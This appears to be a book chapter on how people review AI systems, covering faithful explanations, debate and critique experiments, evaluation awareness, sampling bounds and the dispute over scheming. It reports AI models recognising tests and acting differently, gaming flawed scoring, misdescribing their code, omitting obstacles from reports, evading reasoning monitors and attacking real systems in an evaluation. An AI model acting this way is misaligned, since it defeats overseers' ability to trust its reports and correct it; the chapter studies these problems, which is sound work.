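A rationale can be true and convincing without describing how the model reached its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* points out that a model's explanation describes why an answer is correct, which isn't necessarily why the model gave it. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that explanations can be unfaithful, meaning they don't reflect what led to the model's decision, and so are of little help in verifying how it reasoned.

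A score from a points checklist can be explained completely and accurately. The woman in the Polish example got 61 points because of the answers in the table, and that explanation existed even while the ministry kept it secret. A language model's rationale, however, may not match the calculation that produced its answer.

Whether a model's stated reasons need to be the ones it used depends on what the reviewer wants to know. A doctor deciding whether a patient has pneumonia can check whether the shadow the model cites is in the image and whether it supports the diagnosis. If both are true, it makes little difference whether the model used the shadow. But a hospital deciding whether to trust the model with the next thousand patients needs to know what its answers depend on. If the model relied on a label in the corner of the image, it may fail at another hospital that labels its images differently,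 even though all its rationales were medically sound.

Written reasons are even harder to review in hiring. A model that favours one racial group could write each time that its preferred candidate has more relevant experience. If two résumés are similar, a manager who checks that claim may well find some support for it, and would then accept the rationale and leave the bias in place.

Changing the input is a better test of a model than reading its explanation, because it shows what the model does whether or not the explanation is accurate. An employer can swap the names on two résumés, leave everything else the same, and see whether the recommendation changes. Because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, the employer needs to repeat this with many pairs. A lender could use the same method to explain a decision to an applicant. In CK's case, the EU's highest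 court suggested an explanation of this kind, which tells the applicant how different data would have changed the result. The method wouldn't reveal every step of the model's calculation.

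## Reviewers helped by a second AI

Most of the reviewers in the last chapter had to check a model's reasons by themselves. A reviewer of frontier AI can also get AI help with the checking. Bail judges and Polish caseworkers had no such help. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a person, or a weaker model, check a system more capable than themselves. Four arrangements have been common in experiments:

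| Arrangement | What the person sees | What the person decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questioning | The system's answer and its replies to follow-up questions | Whether the answer is right |
| Critique | The answer and a list of faults that a model claims to have found | Whether each fault is real, and whether the answer is still acceptable |
| Debate | Arguments by two models for opposite answers | Which answer is right |
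| Evidence only | The answer and sources that a model has found, without its verdict | Whether the sources support the answer |

The person makes the final decision in all four. Claude Code's auto mode, which stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, decides in the person's place, so its success doesn't show that people judge better with help. A study can show that only if people do better with the help than without it. They should also do better than if they had accepted the system's answer every time.

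### Critics and debaters in 2024

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained at OpenAI to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless". But they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model made fewer of these false reports than the model alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

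*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) studied debates about a text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The debates helped human judges substantially. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. A persuasive rationale can mislead a reviewer, but in these debates an opponent could point out its flaws.

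However, the single adviser was a weak baseline because it had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who always trusted it would have scored 50%. Real systems choose which answer to defend and are usually right more than half the time.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, used a harder standard. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated which was right, then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always correct. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate.

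A random half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, it suggested looking up the exact meaning of each verb. These suggestions made no significant difference:

| | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| People who also had GPT-4's research questions | 73% |
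| People with online research only | 73% |

The last group had only ten people and was not part of the randomised comparison. Two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment.

On average, participants would have done at least as well by copying GPT-4, though they didn't necessarily copy it. GPT-4 got 12 of the 48 questions wrong, and participants' average score of 74% is about half a question below GPT-4's. So they must have rejected roughly one right answer for each wrong answer they corrected. Rejecting answers at random would have meant rejecting three right answers for every wrong one, so any rejections they made were better than chance. But when there are only two options, rejecting the AI's answers raises the score only if more than half of the rejections are correct, which gets harder as the AI improves.

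Participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Even so, researching the questions made them more confident in its wrong answers. One participant, unable to follow a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Some of the rise may have been reasonable, because failing to find anything that contradicts an answer is evidence for it, though weak evidence if the person doesn't know the subject.

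The suggested research questions were also mediocre. For the 12 wrong answers, experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first wave of participants, people who received the suggestions did slightly worse than those who did not. The difference disappeared in the second wave, which offered $15 for each correct answer, but that wave was also smaller and had different instructions.

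An extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), *Confirmation bias*, describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems each. Those who could only question the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the model's 75%. Those who first read arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the arguments helped only when the model's answer was wrong.

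In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the model had earlier given the wrong one. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may stop working if a model's errors are consistent.

They also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who asked the model more questions were less often right. People with the model may therefore have done better because they answered what they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations,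 so this pattern doesn't prove that asking more questions made people less accurate.

Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods, so their null results are limited evidence about scalable oversight in general. They did not test longer debates, and expert judges might do better. Still, they knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which any such method worked better than just showing people the model's chosen answer.

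### People who judge debates

Newer experiments with human judges give debate some support. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7% among sceptics, whose beliefs most needed correcting.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. In the basic debate experiment, they chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that heard from a single adviser, accuracy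 did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

This is decent evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The two groups also started ten points apart, which makes their gains hard to compare. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, to choose between the statements without a debate, it chose correctly about 85% of the time. People would have done much better by copying its answers. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because debate is meant for cases where nobody can rely on a model's own answer.

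Judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61% of all answers after the debate were right, compared with 74% of answers that people gave with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. When the researchers combined several people's answers and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards produced no measurable improvement.

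### Sources without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested different kinds of help on a task closer to real review. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, asked people to check whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker also rated each sentence. The study focused on 280 sentences that the fact-checker rated with low confidence. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of these, and people without help were right on 69.3%.

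Of nine kinds of AI help, only one significantly improved on that figure. People who saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time:

| | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| People who saw only its evidence | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct |

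If a judgment that differs from the AI's verdict counts as a rejection, *d′* rises from about 0.85 to 1.2, so the evidence helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones even though they never saw the verdicts. People who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the AI was right (up to 86%), but significantly less accurate than people without help when it was wrong.

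A one-round debate neither helped nor hurt, and the researchers suspect that participants may have ignored it. The results may differ from Carro's because these participants could look things up online, while Carro's depended more on the debaters for information.

When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, the raters were more accurate without help, and seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. An employer who tests an assistant on new staff may therefore have to test it again after they have gained experience.

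### Finding a fault and confirming one

An obvious objection is that a person who can't judge the first model can't judge the second either, so adding a second AI doesn't solve the problem. The usual reply is that a fault can be hard to find but easy to confirm once somebody points it out. In the online shop from the chapter on code, customers who spent exactly €100 did not get their discount. A developer might read the code several times without noticing the fault, but if the second AI points it out, the developer can confirm it with one test order.

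An AI critic can save a developer a lot of time. Reading 1,000 lines of code at 400 lines an hour takes two and a half hours. Checking ten possible faults listed by the critic, at two minutes each, takes 20 minutes, even if eight of them turn out to be invented. The developer doesn't have to trust the critic, because they check each fault themselves.

The reply fails if checking the alleged fault takes the same knowledge as finding it. A reviewer can look up a Lojban verb in a dictionary, but may be unable to tell whether an exception to the hearsay rule applies without knowing evidence law. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which supplies solutions with annotated errors for this kind of research, notes that even experts often find AI-generated solutions hard to verify. A reviewer who can't check a critique has to decide which AI to believe, and may reject a sound answer because of an invented fault.

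A critic's help also fails if the critic misses the fault. A developer who confirms ten listed problems learns nothing about an eleventh, and a short list may make the code seem safer than it is. In Recchia's experiment, some participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer because they found nothing against it. Researchers could measure this danger by planting an error, giving some people a critique that omits it, and comparing how often they find the error with how often people without a critique do.

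Debate also requires the two debaters to really oppose each other, a condition that Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) state in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* for the simple form they tested. If neither debater mentions a fault, the judge won't hear about it.

Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were better critics but also produced output that was harder to criticise. Whether review gets easier depends on which of these effects grows faster. The paper also reports that in the games Engels and colleagues studied, every oversight method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. The overseers in those games were AIs, so the results don't show how fast human judgment would fall behind.

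A second model can help even if people can't check its reasons, as long as its warnings are accurate often enough. This may be why the physicians in the last chapter's follow-up trial did better when they saw ratings based on three other models.

### Mistakes that two models share

A second model helps reviewers little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In Recchia's main experiment, GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the questions for checking them. If it got a rule of evidence wrong in an answer, it was unlikely to suggest the question that would have exposed the error.

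Models from different companies also share errors, perhaps because they learn from much of the same text. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 3,957 safety-related tasks, such as spotting deception or judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.41 between people and a model.

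If two reviewers are each wrong in a share *p* of cases and their errors have correlation *φ*, both are wrong in

*p*² + *φ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

of cases. Suppose that each is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong in only one. At a correlation of 0.60, they share 6.4 of the ten errors, and at 0.41 they share 4.7. On these assumptions, a person would be right about more of the model's errors than an equally accurate second model.

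That advantage shrank when people had AI help. In one arrangement, they saw Sonnet's three best answers in random order, with brief reasons. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, had about the same overall accuracy with either kind of help as without it, but they corrected far fewer of the model's errors:

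| | Correct without help, when the model was wrong | Correct with help, when the model was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task divided by Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The groups did better with help when the model was right, so the averages didn't show the loss. In one set of detailed agent plans, groups recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's, while their accuracy on safe plans rose with help. People with help were apparently more willing to approve plans, whether safe or unsafe. Shi and colleagues stress that their comparison is observational, so it can't establish that the help caused the change.

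Offering alternatives did little to protect people from Sonnet's mistakes. In a test on deception, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but one of its other two answers was right, people who picked one of the three chose the right one only 11% of the time.

Combining separate judgments from people and models could preserve the differences between those judgments. Jain's experiment used the AI's answer when its confidence was high and left the other cases to people who had the AI's evidence. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 such combinations across their more varied tasks, and on average these did slightly worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The main difficulty was knowing when to use the human's answer.

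Like Green, they suggest having people record a judgment before seeing any advice. They would test this on the model's confident but wrong answers. A system that sends people only the cases the model is unsure about would never show them those answers.

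## Systems that may behave differently when reviewed

A human reviewer, with or without help from a second AI, judges only the outputs that reach them. To draw conclusions about the rest, an employer has to assume that the system works the same way whether or not anybody checks it. This assumption is safe for a risk score. Allegheny's faulty database queries corrupted scores regardless of which screener would see them. An AI agent takes in far more information about its surroundings, and its errors might depend on signs that somebody will check its work.

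### Goals without consciousness

In terms of behaviour, an AI system has a goal if it steers towards some outcome as circumstances change, for example by trying a second route after somebody blocks the first. The goal is the system's own if neither its developers nor its users intended it. People can worry about such goals without assuming that the system is conscious or feels desire. A system with such a goal might act differently when a reviewer is watching and could stop it.

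Suppose a company trains a programming agent by rewarding it whenever the tests pass. The company wants working code, but the training may produce an agent that aims to pass the tests instead. Such an agent might write sound code while a careful developer reads every line and rejects bad work. If nobody reads the code, it might submit a quick fix that passes the tests but fails for customers.

A system can also behave differently under test without any goal of its own. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the exhaust controls fully only during those tests. The test results misled regulators even though the aim behind the software was Volkswagen's, just as the aims behind the Polish score were the ministry's.

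### What 300 clean reviews prove

Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 tasks. The company checks 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no fault. If a share *r* of all tasks is faulty, the chance of finding none in 300 is

(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰.

This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the tasks, or 100 out of 10,000, are faulty.

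Now suppose the agent recognises 90% of reviews while it is working and makes no mistakes in those. Only about 30 of the 300 reviews then show how it works the rest of the time. The chance of a clean sample becomes (1 − 0.1 × *r*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% only when *r* reaches about 10%. So the same 300 clean reviews are compatible with nearly 1,000 faulty tasks.

As a rule of thumb, the highest fault rate that fits a clean sample is 3 ÷ (*n* × (1 − *a*)), where *n* is the number of reviews and *a* the share that the agent recognises:

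| Share of reviews the agent recognises | Highest fault rate elsewhere that fits 300 clean reviews |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | about 1% |
| 50% | about 2% |
| 90% | about 10% |
| 99% | about 99% |

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The tasks are independent of one another, and the agent is no better at recognising reviews of easy tasks than of hard ones.
- The reviewer finds every fault. If the detection rate is only 50%, the 10% becomes 20%.
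- The agent makes no mistakes in reviews it recognises, and otherwise works exactly as it would without a review.
- It never mistakes ordinary work for a review. If it did, it would work carefully there too, and the true fault rate would be lower.

The 90% figure is invented, and a company would find it hard to measure the real one for its own agent. Checking more tasks helps, but if the agent recognizes 90% of reviews, the company would need 3,000 clean reviews to get back to a bound of 1%.

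An easier remedy is to choose which tasks to review after the agent has finished them. While it works, the agent then can't know which tasks will be reviewed, so a random sample of finished work gives the 1% bound again, provided the reviewer can find the faults. The problem mainly affects reviews that the agent can identify while it works, such as invented test scenarios or actions that need permission. Developers still need these reviews because they have to know how a model behaves before they release it, and because checking finished work can't stop an agent from deleting a database.

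### Evidence that models recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Signs of it often appear in a model's reasoning text. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The study includes examples of reasoning text from OpenAI's o3 model that mentions its task might be a test. In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya, researchers from the same two organisations, wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

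A research lab in Singapore found that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to the South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

Companies now report on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in their system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In May 2026, Anthropic noted "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in Claude Opus 4.8. In June, it called the rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 significant and added that the model did not always verbalize this awareness. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic reported significantly more verbalized awareness than in earlier models.

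Because a model may not mention that it has recognised a test, Anthropic also examines its internal calculations. For each transcript of an automated test, an investigator uses tools that interpret these calculations, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of the test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports these figures and criticises the card for saying little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

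That criticism matters because the 43% could include choices that made the model look better, worse or merely different. If Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly in those 43% and normally in the rest, 300 clean reviews would still limit its fault rate elsewhere to about 1.7%. That would be a small loss compared with the invented example, but a count of affected choices doesn't show whether this happened. Anthropic still rates the risk from misaligned behaviour as low, and the commentator thezvi tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

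### How recognition changes behaviour

The best evidence on the direction of the effect points the opposite way from the usual worry. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether agents respect warnings they encounter during a task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

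All six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning text mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, but in 4.6 to 23.5% of real cases. A company that relied on the test would have underestimated how often these models respected warnings.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the results, since a model that mistakes a genuine warning for an attacker's trick has a reason to ignore it. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they correctly identified the purpose in their reasoning text as respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they identified it as resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

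Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the correct purpose and telling them a wrong one shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions. This is good evidence that what a model seems to believe about a test's purpose, judging by its text and behaviour, can matter more than whether it recognises the test. It's less certain that these beliefs explain the whole gap, because the researchers could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

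A small outside experiment found an effect in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a sentence announcing that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour:

| Share of runs in which the model took the shortcut | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
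| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Testing Fable 5.2 only with the announcement would have underestimated its use of this shortcut by a factor of about five. The 34% measured without the announcement might also be too low, because the model could still have recognised that it was being tested.

These results may not contradict those of Hsu and Arnesen. The added sentence told the models both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured, and in the OpenAI study it was information about a test's purpose that made a difference. But peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, calls it very tentative, and chose the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier tests. Results from one task also can't establish how the model behaves in general.

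The same post describes an automatic grader that marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. After skimming the runs, peralice suspected that the grader was wrong, because the model's description of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the code used different numbers from those in the description. A reviewer who had read only the description would probably have wrongly overruled the grader.

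Better tests are hard to build because they become outdated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that test awareness can make misbehaviour seem rarer or more common than it is. Infobae reports that even simulations based on real conversations can contain inconsistencies that reveal they are simulations. OpenAI therefore also studies how models behave during training and real use.

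Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this work. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce announced that its staff would spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining how well the company's tests capture deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the agreed pilot and gives no results.

### When written reasoning becomes less useful

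Much of this evidence depends on reading what a model writes while it works. Companies also use that text to look for misbehaviour, although a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that this method had become less dependable. Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's description of the decrease as "substantial".

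OpenAI cautions that this finding came largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so the finding mainly shows what Astra can do when told to. OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

That comparison is encouraging, but the number of flags depends on both the model's behaviour and the monitor's detection rate. If the detection rate fell from 80% to 40%, the number of correct flags would halve even if the model misbehaved as often as before. OpenAI's monitors also examine actions, which would limit such a drop, and nothing suggests their detection rate fell by that much. OpenAI could check by having people investigate a random sample of unflagged tasks for both models.

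GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and its reasoning was harder to monitor in some tests, according to its system card (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A model can leave out an obstacle without any aim of its own, but the omission still harms a developer who approves finished work based on the agent's summary.

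### The dispute over scheming

Some researchers go further and ask whether AI systems are "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this research repeats mistakes psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s, when they tried to teach apes language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Many people found such stories convincing until the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

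The critics, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, find a similar reliance on anecdotes in research on scheming. In one well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online and lied to the worker to get past a test that blocks bots. People seldom mention that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticise missing controls. In one experiment, a model gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects after researchers told it to, so the result doesn't show whether it was scheming or following instructions. In other experiments, a model received two conflicting instructions as part of an alarming story, such as to finish a task no matter what and to shut itself down. Summerfield and colleagues propose a harmless comparison, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better.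 If the model wavers just as often between desserts, its wavering about shutdown is weak evidence of a wish to survive.

Summerfield and colleagues' last complaint is about language. One study asked models whether transcripts of conversations came from tests. The models did well, and the researchers concluded that models often know when people are evaluating them. Summerfield and colleagues reply that an image program can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. They also compare a model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster on stage is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home.

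Scheming by AI models may be possible, because training can reward the wrong behaviour, models learn from texts full of human deceit, and agents already set themselves intermediate goals, such as downloading software they need. But researchers have to test what a model can do (its capability) separately from what it tends to do without instructions (its propensity).

This is a fair criticism of much of the early evidence. It matters for human review because an employer who relies on random checks needs to know how often a system misbehaves in ordinary work. A story designed to provoke misbehaviour can show that it is possible, but not how often it happens without such provocation.

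Some researchers reply that capability is dangerous enough by itself. Summerfield and colleagues agree that it creates a risk but consider it a different kind, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This is only partly reassuring, since a compliant model will also obey malicious users.

Hsu and Arnesen later addressed part of the critique. They compared tests with real use and varied the models' information in a controlled experiment, much as the critics had recommended. The models also commented on their own situation instead of classifying somebody else's transcripts. This makes the evidence that models recognise tests hard to dismiss as anecdotal. But the study also supports the sceptics, because recognising a test did not by itself change behaviour, and a mistaken guess about a test's purpose can look like bad intent.

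OpenAI reported that its agents attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026.

### Tests, loopholes and lasting aims

A model can recognise a test, exploit a badly specified task or pursue a lasting aim, and evidence of one of these doesn't establish the others. They also have different consequences for a company that reviews a sample of an agent's work:

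| Behaviour | Example | Effect on the sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising a test | The reasoning text mentions that the task looks artificial | None, unless the model then acts differently |
| Exploiting a badly specified task | The agent makes the tests pass without repairing the program | None, if it does this whether or not anyone checks |
| Pursuing a lasting aim | The agent steers towards the same unrequested outcome in many different tasks | The sample misleads if the agent holds back when it expects a review |

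Current models differ widely in how often they exploit badly specified tasks. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems, measured how often models took advantage of flawed scoring in 25 scenarios. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, GPT-6.2 Astra shows more evaluation awareness than its predecessor, so its rate in ordinary work could be higher than 0.8%, or lower if Hsu and Arnesen's result applied here.

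A model can take shortcuts like the empty stand-ins in the Bun translation without having a lasting aim. A reviewer can deal with a loophole as Sumner did, by finding an example and specifying the task better.

The evidence for lasting aims is much weaker. To show that a model has such an aim, researchers would have to find it working towards the same outcome in unrelated tasks, without any instruction or story that suggests that outcome. They would also have to check that the behaviour persists when the wording changes, and that a harmless version of the scenario doesn't produce the same pattern. None of the studies described here does all of this.

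If an agent did have such an aim, its errors could do far more damage than the same number of unrelated faults, which might each annoy one customer. For example, if a thousand of its changes in 10,000 tasks all weakened the same security system, together they could do serious harm, even if each looked trivial to the person who reviewed it.
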